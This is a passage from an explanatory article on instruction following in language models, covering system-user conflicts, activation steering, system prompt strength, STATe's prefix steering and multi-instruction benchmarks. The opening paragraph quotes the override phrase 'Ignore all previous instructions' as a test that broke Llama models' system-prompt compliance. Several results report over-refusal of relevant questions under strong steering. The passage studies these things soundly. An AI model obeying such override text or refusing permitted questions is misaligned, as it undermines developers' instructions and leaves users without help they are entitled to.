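The two Llamas and Qwen were less likely to follow an instruction when it was moved into the system prompt. The move made almost no difference for Gemma-3-27B, possibly because its chat template merges the system text into the user's turn. The 70-billion-parameter Llama did far worse than the much smaller Gemma-4-E4B, so size alone doesn't explain the differences between models. When the user's message began with "Ignore all previous instructions", the Llamas followed the system prompt in at most 2% of cases, while the three models at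 the top of the table had no comparable drop.

### Predicting and changing which side wins

Balp-Straffon and colleagues then recorded the model's activations at the last token of the prompt, before the reply began, and fitted simple linear classifiers, called probes, to predict which side would win. On Llama-3.1-8B the best probe reached a balanced accuracy of 97%, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier given only the pair of constraints, the prompt styles and the direction reached 80%, so the activations held information beyond these. Results on Qwen2.5-7B and gpt-oss-20b were similar.

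A probe also defines a direction in activation space, and adding that direction during generation tests whether it affects the outcome. The researchers did this on Llama-3.1-8B with four conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings". They trained one probe for each conflict, averaged the four directions, and added the result at the twelfth layer. Among replies that were not broken text, compliance with the system prompt rose from 13.2% to 53.0%.

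The average worked better than any single direction in it, giving 39.5% at a lower strength, compared with 11% to 26% for the single directions. A direction that predicts the outcome well can still work poorly for steering. The one that best separated the two outcomes on these four conflicts reached only 15.6% and caused refusals and repetition.

Steering also had little effect in two of the eight combinations of conflict and direction. In one of them, the system prompt asked for JSON and the user asked for plain text, and the intervention could not get the model to write JSON. The reverse case reached 85%, so the intervention could stop the model from writing JSON when the user asked for it.

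Some apparent successes were poor replies. When asked for money-saving tips in the present tense, the steered model wrote a gloomy list of things the reader "will not be able to" do. The checker searched for past-tense verbs, found few, and counted the reply as present tense. In another, the model opened with "Hello", as the system prompt required, then wrote that it couldn't engage in conversation before giving a shortened explanation of photosynthesis. A prefix could have supplied the "Hello" without altering the model's activations, but no opening word can ensure that a whole reply stays in the present tense. The steering results cover one model and four conflicts over form, so they may not hold for conflicts over content or safety.

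### System prompt strength

A model's habits can override an instruction even when nobody contradicts it, as when a model told to play a six-year-old gives the melting point of iron. Dong and colleagues introduced system prompt strength to amplify the effect a system prompt already has. The method works on logits, the raw scores for each token that the softmax function turns into probabilities.

At each token, the software runs the model twice on the same user message and the same reply so far. One run has the developer's system prompt and gives the logits z_sys. The other has a default prompt, such as "You are a helpful assistant", and gives z_def. The software subtracts the second set from the first, multiplies the difference by a strength α, and adds it to z_sys:

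p_α = softmax(z_sys + α(z_sys − z_def))

It draws the next token from p_α, appends it to both contexts, and repeats. With α = 0 the model behaves as usual under the developer's prompt. The formula is equivalent to making each token's new probability proportional to p_sys × (p_sys / p_def)^α. A token gains if the system prompt multiplied its probability by a larger factor than it did for the other candidates.

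Suppose the reply about plastics has only three possible first tokens, and the system prompt asks for a concrete example. The numbers in the first two columns are invented, and the rest are calculated from the formula.

| First token | Default prompt | With the instruction (α = 0) | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Plastic" | 70% | 55% | 32% | 10% |
| "Rwanda" | 28% | 35% | 32% | 16% |
| "For" | 2% | 10% | 37% | 74% |

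The instruction made "For" five times as likely, so at α = 1 its weight is 0.10 × 5 = 0.5. The weights for "Plastic" and "Rwanda" are about 0.43 and 0.44, and dividing each weight by the total gives the percentages. At α = 2, nine replies in ten open with an example, but "For" has displaced "Rwanda", which leads to an equally good example. The method amplifies the largest proportional changes, whether or not the developer cared about them.

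Dong and colleagues tested five models on several benchmarks. OffTopicEval gives a model a narrow role, such as medical assistant, and measures how often it accepts questions within that role and refuses others. Prompt-Steering measures, on a scale from 0 to 1, how far statements about a persona shift the model's answers on personality, politics, ethics and risk. The Prompt-Steering scores below are for one such statement. Each cell gives the results at α = 0, 1 and 2.

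| Model | IFEval strict accuracy (%) | Relevant questions accepted (%) | Off-topic questions refused (%) | Prompt-Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 63.8 / 65.0 / 60.3 | 53.3 / 36.5 / 25.1 | 65.5 / 76.2 / 86.0 | 0.60 / 0.71 / 0.73 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 66.9 / 68.0 / 61.0 | 88.8 / 83.8 / 75.0 | 33.1 / 46.5 / 59.2 | 0.69 / 0.76 / 0.80 |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 68.3 / 70.4 / 65.6 | 90.4 / 79.9 / 73.1 | 51.9 / 61.3 / 78.6 | 0.76 / 0.80 / 0.83 |
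| Llama-3.1-8B | 71.8 / 80.3 / 76.7 | 98.9 / 72.5 / 43.9 | 17.9 / 60.6 / 80.7 | 0.76 / 0.82 / 0.87 |
| Olmo, 32 billion | 78.9 / 81.5 / 73.9 | 80.3 / 66.0 / 61.0 | 50.3 / 75.5 / 77.2 | 0.83 / 0.88 / 0.91 |

A strength of 1 raised every model's IFEval score, by about 3 points on average and by 8.5 for Llama. At a strength of 2, four of the five models scored below their starting point. Prompt-Steering scores rose throughout. On OffTopicEval, the models refused more off-topic questions, but they also refused more of the questions they were supposed to answer. At a strength of 2, Llama refused more than half of these.

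The method had its largest effect on instructions that oppose the model's training. When Qwen-2.5-14B was told to play a student who is weak at math, it still solved 91% of the problems, but at a strength of 2 it solved only 11%. Its accuracy when playing a strong student also fell, from 92.5% to 75.5%. Dong and colleagues recommend starting with a strength between 0.5 and 1 and raising it only if the model still doesn't follow the prompt.

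Contrasting with a description of the unwanted behavior instead of the default prompt reduces some of the damage. For OffTopicEval, the researchers used a prompt describing an overly helpful assistant that answers everything regardless of its role. At a strength of 2, Llama accepted 97.1% of relevant questions and refused 55.3% of off-topic ones. But it refused only 3.5% of off-topic questions written to disguise their subject, compared with 30.4% when the contrast was with the default prompt.

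## Why only one prefix can be used at each step

Each step of a text can begin with only one prefix, whereas a context can hold many instructions at once. Bamberger and colleagues make this limit a design rule for STATe-of-Thoughts (STATe), their system for writing a text as a series of steered steps.

### How STATe builds a text

STATe adapts Tree of Thoughts, a 2023 method in which a program generates several candidates for each step, scores them, and continues only from the best. Tree of Thoughts relies on random sampling to make the candidates differ, but they often turn out similar. STATe gives each candidate a different action, a named steering choice for that step.

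An action takes one option from each of several dimensions. For arguments the dimensions are the subtopic of a claim and its structure. Each has ten options, so there are 100 possible actions. The subtopics for the plastics task include microplastics and human health, the failure of recycling, and the success of existing bans. The structures are discourse relations, and each has a fixed opening:

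| Structure | Prefix |
|---|---|
| Causal reasoning | Therefore |
| Conditional | If |
| Concession and contrast | However |
| Addition and elaboration | Moreover |
| Evidence and authority | Evidence shows that |
| Exemplification | For example |
| Clarification and specification | In other words |
| Emphasis and evaluation | Importantly |
| Sequence and transition | Next |
| Conclusion and summary | In conclusion |

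The system works in a loop:

1. A controller takes the request and the claims so far, and picks up to n actions.
2. The generator writes one claim for each action, continuing from a prefill that the action supplies.
3. An evaluator scores every partial argument that results.
4. Beam search keeps the k partial arguments with the highest scores and drops the others. The loop then starts again from each survivor.

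After at most d steps, the generator turns each surviving series of claims into a finished argument. The evaluator scores these arguments too, and the program returns the highest-scoring one. The controller can end a branch early by choosing the FINISH action.

Bamberger and colleagues built two kinds of controller. One prompts a language model to name an action, but the model tends to keep naming the same one, which defeats the purpose of branching. The other uses a reranker, a model that scores how well a document matches a query. The query contains the request and the claims so far, and the document describes one action. The reranker scores every action, and the controller takes the top n.

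The evaluator also has two main versions. One is a language model that rates persuasiveness, coherence and relevance from 1 to 7, but it tends to give every good candidate perfect scores, which barely helps the search choose among them. The other is a reranker, which avoids this by scoring each candidate on a continuous scale.

Beam search limits how many claims the program generates. With n actions and d steps, the program would generate n + n² + … + nᵈ claims if it kept every branch. If it keeps at most k branches per step, the total is at most n(1 + (d − 1)k). For three actions, three steps and two branches kept per step, that is at most 15 claims instead of 39.

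One of the argument experiments used 100 actions, 250 survivors and three steps. A single tree could then contain 100 first claims, 10,000 second claims and 25,000 third claims, compared with a million third claims under full branching. Because 100 branches were enough to try every action on every partial argument, the evaluator did nearly all of the selecting.

### One step of the plastics argument

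Suppose the controller picks the success of existing bans as the subtopic and exemplification as the structure. When the program looks up this action, it gets a guidance note from the subtopic and a prefix from the structure. Subtopics have no prefixes, so the two dimensions never both supply an opening.

The table shows the resulting context in order, leaving out the template's markers and the tags around each step.

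| Part of the context | Text | Source |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The task, the format of a step, and the rule for writing the final answer | Developer |
| User turn | The topic and the stance to argue for | User |
| Assistant turn | The earlier steps | Program and model |
| Assistant turn | A heading for internal reasoning, then "I should examine case studies from Rwanda, the EU, Kenya" and so on | Program, from the subtopic |
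| Assistant turn | A heading for the claim, then "For example" | Program, from the structure |
| Assistant turn | The rest of the claim, about California's ban | Model |

In the current version of the system, the guidance and the prefix go into the assistant turn, while the rule for the final answer goes into the system prompt. STATe's actions steer only the claims, so the rule has to govern how the model turns them into a finished argument. The strictest of the rule's four versions requires the model to copy the claims almost word for word, and the loosest allows it to treat them as private notes.

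In another example from Bamberger and colleagues, the model follows the prefix more closely than the note. The note is about the burden that plastics place on future generations, and the prefix is "If". The model continues with a claim that current levels of plastic waste will permanently harm marine ecosystems. The claim has the conditional structure the action called for, but its content has drifted from future generations toward marine life, a separate subtopic in the action space.

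### The argument for the rule

Bamberger and colleagues explain the rule briefly. All dimensions can supply guidance, but only one can supply a prefix, because the prefix has a fixed position and sets the beginning of the step. Written out in full, the argument is:

1. Each step starts at a single position, the end of the text so far.
2. A prefix fixes the words at that position.
3. Two different openings cannot both stand there.
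4. Therefore only one dimension can have the prefix.

The third premise needs a small correction, because a text can begin with two different strings if one is the beginning of the other. A claim that opens with "For example, in Kenya" also opens with "For example". None of STATe's ten openings is the beginning of another, so a claim can begin with only one of them.

Instructions rarely conflict in this way, since one claim can give an example, mention Kenya and stay under 40 words. A program can also put several guidance notes in a row, because they come before the claim and the model doesn't have to continue the last sentence of a note.

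A more capable model would face the same limit on prefixes, since the limit comes from the layout of the text.

### Joining two openings

A developer could write one opening that fixes both the structure and the subtopic, such as "For example, Rwanda's ban on plastic bags". This is a single string, so it satisfies all three premises. The conclusion therefore holds only if each dimension must have a separate opening. A joined opening in effect merges the two dimensions into one with 100 options.

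The pieces have to fit together in the order they appear. "Consider Rwanda" can follow "For example", but it can't follow "If" or "Evidence shows that". A noun phrase such as "bans in Rwanda and Kenya" can follow all ten of STATe's prefixes, although eight of them need a comma first. If a developer phrased every subtopic as a noun phrase, a program could assemble the 100 openings from 20 parts. Otherwise someone would have to write all 100 by hand.

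A grammatical opening may still not make sense. "In other words, bans in Rwanda and Kenya" works only if the previous claim was already about such bans. The number of combinations also grows quickly. Bamberger and colleagues point out that causal reasoning could equally begin with "Because", "Therefore" or "As a result". Three wordings for every structure would give 300 joined openings, and a third dimension with five options would bring the total to 1,500.

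Longer openings also leave the model fewer choices. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 2% of unsteered claims begin with "For example" and 1% of those continue with "Rwanda's ban on plastic bags". Only 0.02% of unsteered claims would then begin with the joined opening. Every claim about existing bans would be about Rwanda, whereas the guidance note let the model choose California. This is a serious drawback for a system meant to produce varied arguments.

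### Giving each dimension its own field

A developer can also get around the rule by dividing a step into labeled fields. A template might have one field for a place, which the developer opens with "Kenya", and another for the claim, which the developer opens with "For example". Each field has its own beginning, so both openings can be used.

A model that generates from left to right still has to fill the fields one at a time. The program stops the model after the first field, adds the next label and opening, and lets it continue. Each field is therefore a separate step that takes its own round of generation and can use only one prefix.

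The program can avoid the extra round by writing the whole first field itself, as STATe does with its field for internal reasoning. But text in a completed field is only guidance for the claim, because it doesn't supply the claim's first words. With "Kenya" in the place field, the model could still write a claim about California.

Fields suit output where readers or programs expect them, such as a product record. A persuasive argument normally has no visible fields, so another pass would have to remove the labels and join the contents. That pass might also reword the developer's fixed openings.

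### Using a new prefix at the next step

The rule applies to each step separately, so the program can supply another opening once the model has finished a claim. An argument with three claims could use "If", "For example" and "Therefore" in turn. Ten structures allow 10³ = 1,000 such sequences, and the 100 combinations of structure and subtopic allow 100³, or a million.

Two dimensions could also alternate, for example with the structure supplying the prefix for the first claim and the subtopic supplying it for the second. But then neither dimension would control the opening of every claim, and the two would still never control the same opening.

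Shorter steps allow more prefixes. If every sentence were a step, the first sentence of a two-sentence claim could begin with "For example" and the second with "The cost to taxpayers". But the model has to stop generating at each additional step, and the supplied words make up a larger share of the text. If the steps get short enough, the developer is writing the argument instead of the model.

A step can also have no prefix. In their creative-writing experiments, Bamberger and colleagues combined five personality traits with five audience age groups, and all 25 resulting actions used only guidance. They still call these actions "prefix-based interventions" because they use "prefix" loosely for anything in the prefill. The results are therefore evidence about guidance, not about fixed opening words.

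### Models that can fill gaps

A step starts at a single position when a model generates text from left to right. A typical diffusion language model instead starts with a row of masks, which are placeholders for tokens, and replaces them over several rounds. It can use the text on both sides of a mask to predict the token there, so a developer can fix words anywhere in the output and have the model fill in the rest.

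*TimpaTeks* (2026) uses this ability to edit existing text. It masks only selected tokens, and the model regenerates them to fit the unchanged words around them. In the plastics task, a developer could similarly fix "For example" at the start of a claim and "in Rwanda" in the middle, and have the model fill in masked tokens after each phrase. The structure and the subtopic would then each determine some of the claim's exact words.

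In *Thinking Inside the Mask*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2025) contrast such "in-place" prompting with the "prefix-only" prompting of ordinary models. Their method, ICE, inserts prompts for step-by-step reasoning among the masked positions, and it can stop early when the model is confident. On GSM8K, it improved accuracy by up to 17.29% with a 4.12-fold speedup. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, it was up to 276.67 times faster with competitive accuracy. These results are good evidence that a model can use text fixed in the middle of its output, but they concern reasoning and speed and don't show whether a model would follow a chosen rhetorical structure equally well.

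*In-Place Instruction Following in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a 2025 method, Template Infilling, that places fixed structural phrases throughout a reply and has the model fill in the text between them. The study itself applies this idea to instructions, which a user can place inside a text to control one passage while keeping the whole coherent. Safety research cited in the study finds that this flexibility also gives attackers new ways to attack the model.

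*Multi-Target Few-Shot Prompting with Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that a developer who fills gaps with a diffusion model has to set aside masked positions before generation, usually without knowing how long the missing text should be. Six masks between "For example" and "in Rwanda" may be too few. A left-to-right model avoids this problem because it can continue until the claim is complete. However, it only writes continuations, so even if a developer shows it the words that should follow the gap, its text may not join up with them.

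Even a diffusion model can't put two phrases in the same position, so "For example" and "However" can't both come first in a claim. The model helps only when one of them can move, as in "For example, bans in Kenya, however unpopular at first", where "however" no longer marks a contrast between claims. A place name is much easier to move than a word whose function depends on its position.

### Which dimension should get the prefix

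With an ordinary left-to-right model, a developer who wants to steer several dimensions has to choose one for the prefix. Based on their experiments, Bamberger and colleagues recommend the structural dimension because it directly shapes the opening of each step.

The advice makes sense for English prose. Discourse relations have short, conventional markers that usually come at the start of a sentence. "However" signals some kind of contrast but leaves the subject of the claim open. Subtopics have no such markers, so to set the subtopic to microplastics with a prefix, a developer would have to name microplastics in the first few words, which also settles much of the sentence. Style is even harder to set with a prefix. Another of the team's action spaces includes figurative language and an urgent tone, which can run through a whole claim and have no standard opening.

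Guidance suits these dimensions better but gives weaker control. In the plastics experiment, fewer claims covered the chosen subtopic than had the chosen structure. Part of that gap may come from the properties themselves, since whoever checks a claim can recognize its structure from the stock phrase alone.

Some choices don't need to be made through the prefix. Bamberger and colleagues suggest that the target audience, topic and stance can stay the same throughout an argument, so a developer can set them once for the whole text. In other tasks, the prefix is best used to control a different dimension, such as the format when the output has to be JSON.

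Some structural prefixes suit only certain positions in an argument, so Bamberger and colleagues propose either restricting the actions available at each position or writing variants of a prefix for different contexts. Both options make the action space more work to design, but neither requires a second prefix at the same step.

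## How several instructions combine

A developer who wants a text to have several properties can put several instructions in the context, one after another. If the original context is x and the instructions are I₁ to Iₖ, the model draws its reply y from

p(y | x, I₁, …, Iₖ)

This formula allows a reply to follow some instructions and break others. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) gives the example of a short essay about renewable energy that must avoid the letter "e", have exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, use no word longer than eight letters, and include "solar", "carbon" and "wind". A model can easily meet three of these conditions and miss the fourth.

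### Following each instruction and following all of them

Researchers report two different rates for such requests. The per-instruction rate is the share of all individual instructions that the model followed. The all-met rate is the share of replies in which it followed every one. For m replies with k instructions each, let sᵢⱼ be 1 if reply i follows instruction j and 0 if it doesn't. Then

per-instruction rate = (1/mk) Σᵢ Σⱼ sᵢⱼ

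all-met rate = (1/m) Σᵢ Πⱼ sᵢⱼ

Suppose a model writes ten arguments about plastics under four instructions and fails four of the 40 checks. The per-instruction rate is 90%. The all-met rate, the share of arguments that meet all four instructions, is 60% if the failures fall in four different arguments and 90% if they all fall in one.

A useful baseline assumes that the model follows each instruction with the same probability p and that the failures are independent. The all-met rate is then pᵏ:

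| Per-instruction rate | 5 instructions | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.003% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 37% |

If failures on different instructions are independent, a model would have to follow each of 100 instructions about 99.9% of the time to satisfy all of them in 90% of replies. Without independence, a model that follows each of ten instructions 95% of the time could satisfy all ten in as few as 50% of replies, if no two failures occur in the same reply, or as many as 95%, if the failures always coincide.

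Developers who use this baseline to predict a model's behavior usually also assume that the model follows an instruction as reliably when given several as when given only that one. This assumption causes most of the error in their predictions.

### Why rates measured alone mislead

In *When Instructions Multiply*, Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) built two tests that increase the number of instructions while keeping the task the same. ManyIFEval takes 216 writing tasks and adds one to ten instructions, such as using an exact number of bullet points or avoiding certain words. StyleMBPP adds one to six style rules to 500 Python programming problems. The instructions in each prompt are compatible, and programs check whether the model follows each one.

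The table shows results on ManyIFEval. The last two columns are the tenth powers of the rates in the second and third columns.

| Model | One instruction alone | Each of ten together | All ten met | Predicted from the rate alone | Predicted from the rate together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 95% | 75% | 2% | 60% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 96% | 87% | 19% | 66% | 25% |
| GPT-4o | 94% | 85% | 21% | 54% | 20% |
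| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 92% | 38% | 60% | 43% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95% | 93% | 48% | 60% | 48% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 100% | 98% | 78% | 100% | 82% |

Harada and colleagues did this calculation more precisely, with a separate success rate for each instruction. They estimated how often a model would follow all ten instructions by multiplying the ten rates. The estimate was off by 34 percentage points on average when each rate was measured with the instruction given alone, but by two points when the rates were measured with all ten given together. So the failures were close to independent, but each instruction was harder to follow alongside the others.

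Measuring every combination would take too many tests, so the researchers also fitted a logistic regression for each model that uses only the number of instructions, n:

log(P / (1 − P)) = a + bn

Here P is the all-met rate, and a and b are fitted numbers. Every added instruction multiplies the odds of meeting all of them by the same factor. For GPT-4o, the measured odds fell by a little over a quarter with each instruction between the fifth and the tenth. The regression predicted results for new combinations of ten instructions with an average error of about two points. It was less reliable beyond the range of its data. When the researchers fitted it on at most five instructions, the average error at ten was 15 points.

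An average over instructions can also hide one that the model rarely follows. On StyleMBPP, Claude 3.5 Sonnet followed six style rules 80% of the time on average. If it followed each rule independently at that rate, it would meet all six in about 26% of its programs. It did so in only 1%, while GPT-4o did so in 68%. Claude kept every line within 79 characters 97% of the time when that was the only rule, but only 2% of the time when the other five were added. One of those five required the MIT license notice, and a model that writes a paragraph of that notice as a single line breaks the limit.

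These figures depend on the programmatic checks. When Harada and colleagues had GPT-4o judge the replies to ten instructions instead, it passed 66% of them, while the programmatic checks passed 21%.

The models are now old, but the pattern persists in newer ones. Vasileva tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on up to 12 instructions drawn from 36 types. The average per-instruction rate for k instructions was close to

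72% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

When given eight instructions, the models followed 41% of the instructions overall and followed all eight in 5.7% of replies. GPT-5.5 did best, following every instruction in more than half of its replies when given up to six. For 12 of the 15 models, the share of replies that followed every instruction had dropped below half by three instructions.

The decline depended heavily on the type of instruction. Models always wrote the right number of sentences when that was the only instruction, but did so only 54% of the time across the whole test. The corresponding rates for avoiding a given word were 98% and 90%. Avoiding a word is easy for a model, but writing a set number of sentences requires it to keep track of the whole text.

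Vasileva's absolute scores probably understate how well models follow instructions in ordinary use. Many of the instructions are puzzles, such as writing sentences whose word counts read the same forwards and backwards, which models managed only 42% of the time when it was the only instruction. Output limits also lowered some models' scores. Raising Claude Opus 4.7's limit from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens moved it from tenth place to second. The programs that check responses can also be too literal. In an earlier version of the test, 78% of GPT-5.4 Pro's failures to avoid a letter came from added notes that the letter had been avoided, because the notes themselves contained it.

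In Vasileva's test, asking models to plan before writing did not help, but having them check and correct the reply in a second pass let some models handle about one more instruction. Generating five replies and keeping any that met every instruction raised the success rate by at most 22 to 24 percentage points. Five independent attempts would have raised it by 51 to 54 points, but a model tends to fail the same prompt in the same way each time. In Harada and colleagues' tests, reasoning models did better than comparable models without reasoning, and more reasoning effort raised the rate at which o3-mini met all ten instructions from 53% to 78%.

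### From ten rules to thousands

In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models for a business report that included between 10 and 500 given words, counting each word as one instruction. With 500 words, the best model included 68% of them. According to Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026), the models declined in three ways as the number of words grew. OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were almost perfect up to a threshold and then got worse quickly. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily, while GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout declined most early on.

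Those results are out of date. Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI agents, repeated the test for a 2026 post, *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions*. Three of the original models gave curves similar to their old ones, within about ten points at 500 words. Newer models included all 500, so Arize enlarged the vocabulary to 10,000 words. GPT-5.5 included about 99% of the required words up to 5,000, apart from one dip at 4,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of 5,000, and DeepSeek V4 Pro included just over half of 2,000.

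With this many words to include, models also failed in ways other than leaving words out. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes used its whole output limit on reasoning and wrote little or no report, and GPT-5.5 sometimes stopped partway and objected to the task. At a per-instruction rate of 99%, about 50 of 5,000 words are still missing, so the all-met rate can be close to zero.

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, found a much lower limit with a different mixture of rules. The task was to write a short essay that followed 10 to 160 rules. Five rules were always present: a word-count range, the number of paragraphs, the first word, the closing sentence, and a ban on exclamation marks. The others required or forbade particular words. Eliav wrote the rules in four formats (plain text, markdown, prose and a table), placed them in either the system prompt or the user's message, and ran 20 trials of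 every combination. The table shows the share of essays that followed every rule, averaged over formats and placements.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 | 40 | 80 | 120 and 160 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen, 35 billion parameters | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 0% |
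| Qwen, 27 billion | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 0% |

When given 40 rules, Claude Sonnet 5 followed all of them in 24% of its essays, even though the 30 added rules were mostly easier than the five fixed ones. The share would have been 77% if the model had followed each rule as reliably as it did with ten rules and failures were independent.

The format of the rules made little difference to most models, and no format was best for all of them. The exception was Gemini Flash, which did much worse with prose and tables at 40 and 80 rules. Many of its failed replies contained no essay, only what looked like the end of an internal check of the rules. For most models, the placement of the rules mattered more than the choice between markdown and plain text, but no placement was consistently better. With 160 rules, moving them to the user's message raised Claude Haiku's per-instruction rate by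 6.6 points, lowered Gemini Flash's by 8.7, and made no clear difference for Claude Sonnet 5.

Eliav's results and Arize's differ partly because the models and tasks were different. A report with no length limit has room for 500 required words. In a short essay with a word limit, each required word leaves less room for the others, and the model must also count words and paragraphs. The number of instructions a model can follow therefore depends on the kind of instruction and the standard of success.

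### Measuring load without changing the task

In most of these tests, adding instructions also makes the task harder, because all the instructions constrain the same text. Kutomanov designed a test to avoid this. A model receives a meaningless text and a list of rules, each of which replaces one word with another. Each rule affects only its own words, so following one never makes another harder to follow. A program can determine the correct answer at every position.

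Kutomanov ran the test on GPT-4o mini, with 2,958 requests and 642,430 individual replacements. The model could follow about 37 or 38 rules and still make 95% of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, that limit fell to 18 or 19 rules. Accuracy also depended on the text's length, the word's position and the rule's place in the list.

Making the instructions independent did not remove the decline, so some of it must come from the model and not from conflicts between the requirements. Even the 95% standard is loose, because if each text used each of 37 rules once and errors were independent, only about 15% of texts would be fully correct. The result covers one small model that is now well behind the best, and the task is very different from ordinary writing.

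### A second task or a longer conversation

A second task can also make a model less likely to follow an instruction. In *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, Mittal (2026) added a second task, such as a trivia question, an arithmetic problem or a long article to summarize, to writing requests with a formatting rule. The three models tested (o4-mini, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama-3.3-70B, all since superseded) followed the rule 86% to 89% of the time without a second task, and 67% to 72% of the time when the second task was five arithmetic problems.

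Compliance fell little for bans on commas or particular words, and most for rules about the end of the reply. With one arithmetic problem in the prompt, DeepSeek's success at ending with a required phrase fell by 50 percentage points, though Mittal had only six examples of each rule. The prompt may also have been ambiguous, since a model could put the phrase at the end of the essay and then solve the arithmetic problem, which the checker would count as a failure.

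In another version, Mittal put the rule under a prominent heading and ended the prompt with a reminder to follow all formatting instructions. Compliance was between 90% and 100%. But this version also dropped the original writing task, so the reminder may explain only part of the result.

Adding a formatting rule also affected the other task, lowering o4-mini's accuracy on single arithmetic problems from 93% to 86%. With a rule, the model solved only 27% of problems in groups of three, but Mittal did not report a result for such groups without a rule, so the size of the rule's own effect there is unclear.

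Models also follow standing instructions less accurately as a conversation gets longer. *SEQUOR* (2026) tests this in simulated conversations, using constraints taken from real ones, such as a style or a language. According to Kutomanov's review, accuracy fell by more than 11% over 50 turns with a single constraint, and by more than 38% with several. It fell by more than 40% when the user introduced the constraints one at a time. Replacing a constraint midway brought accuracy back to its starting level, but accuracy then declined faster. A language model judged the replies and wrongly rejected 11.5% of the correct ones, so the result for a single constraint is the least certain.

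MMMT-IF, a 2024 test, used programs instead of a judge to check whether models followed instructions. Models from that year answered questions about images over 20 turns while up to six formatting rules accumulated. The share of rules they followed fell from 81% on the first turn to 64% on the last. Repeating all the rules at the end of the context raised the share by 22 points on average, which suggests that much of the difficulty was in finding instructions scattered through the conversation. A later benchmark, AdvancedIF, includes some long conversations. The best model, GPT-5, satisfied every criterion in 78% of the benchmark's cases on average.

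Applications that run AI agents often combine all these demands. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected instructions from such applications, with an average of 11.9 constraints each. The best model fully satisfied fewer than 30% of the instructions, and performance generally fell as instructions got longer or contained more constraints. *AGENTIF* suggests splitting a task into parts with shorter instructions. Stepwise systems such as STATe do something similar by supplying guidance for one claim at a time.

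### Order

The order of instructions can affect which ones a model follows, but the effect varies with the model and the number of instructions. In an experiment by Li and colleagues that Kutomanov describes, models wrote texts with up to 20 required words. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 included words from early in the list more often, while Llama 3 8B favored late ones. Jaroslawicz and colleagues found that models made more errors on words toward the end of a list, mainly when it had 150 to 200 words. The bias was small for short lists, and in very long lists errors occurred throughout.

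*Order Matters* (2025) found that models did best when the hardest constraints came first. If a prompt asks for an argument about plastics, limits the number of sentences and bans commas, the sentence limit would probably go first, because in Harada and colleagues' test GPT-4o followed instructions about the number of sentences 73% of the time and avoided commas every time.

Vasileva shuffled the instructions in every prompt and found almost no relationship between an instruction's position and its success. Random shuffling rarely puts instructions in order from hard to easy, so deliberately using that order could still help. Opposite position biases in different models could also cancel out in an average.

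### Overlap

Two instructions overlap when they depend on the same feature of the text. For instance, a developer might ask for five sentences and also ask that their first letters spell "solar". A model that writes only four sentences breaks both instructions.

Vasileva measured how often pairs of instructions failed together, using a correlation that is 0 for unrelated failures and 1 for failures that always coincide. The average was only 0.07, but it was 0.50 for a sentence count paired with an acrostic. A model that followed each of those two instructions in 80% of replies would follow both in 64% if the failures were unrelated, and in 72% with a correlation of 0.50.

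Overlap therefore makes a model more likely to follow all the instructions together than the individual success rates suggest. Overlap can also lower those individual rates, as the 79-character limit may have done for Claude 3.5 Sonnet when a program also needed a license notice.

### Contradiction

If a developer asks for exactly three sentences whose first letters spell "solar", no reply can satisfy both instructions, because "solar" has five letters. If both instructions come from the same message, they have equal authority, so ranking them by source can't settle the conflict. OpenAI's rules then favor the later one, but a model may follow whichever is easier.

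Vasileva wrote 444 prompts that no reply could satisfy. One kind banned a letter but required words containing it, for example banning "e" and asking for "telephone". The model included the required words in 73% to 100% of cases and avoided the letter in at most 7%. Adding two to six compatible instructions did not change this pattern. When prompts banned digits but asked for numbers, the model usually followed the ban rather than the instruction to include numbers.

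These results don't necessarily show a preference, because the two instructions differ in difficulty. Including "telephone" takes one word, but avoiding a letter throughout a text is hard, and models managed it only 47% of the time when it was the only instruction. A developer who cares about the harder instruction would do better to remove the contradiction than to rely on how the model resolves it.

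### Adding a prefix

A developer can combine any number of instructions with a step's one prefix, f. The model then draws the continuation z from

p(z | x, I₁, …, Iₖ, f)

When the prefix and the instructions agree, they can control different parts of the text. The prefix "For example" fixes how a claim about plastics begins, and an instruction to name a country and a year makes the rest of the claim less likely to be vague. Bamberger and colleagues combine prefixes and instructions this way in STATe.

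A prefix can also satisfy an instruction so that the model doesn't have to. For example, a developer could meet Eliav's rule about the essay's first word by supplying that word. The benefit depends on how often the model would have failed to follow the instruction. If the model follows each of ten instructions 95% of the time, guaranteeing one of them raises the all-met rate only from 60% to 63%. If the model would have followed that one only half the time, guaranteeing it doubles the all-met rate. A prefix can't guarantee a closing sentence or a word count, because those depend on text the model has yet to write.

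The response always begins with the prefix, even when an instruction conflicts with it. The prefix "For example" violates an instruction to avoid the letter "e" before the model generates any tokens. The model also cannot follow an instruction to begin with "However", because it cannot change the prefix.

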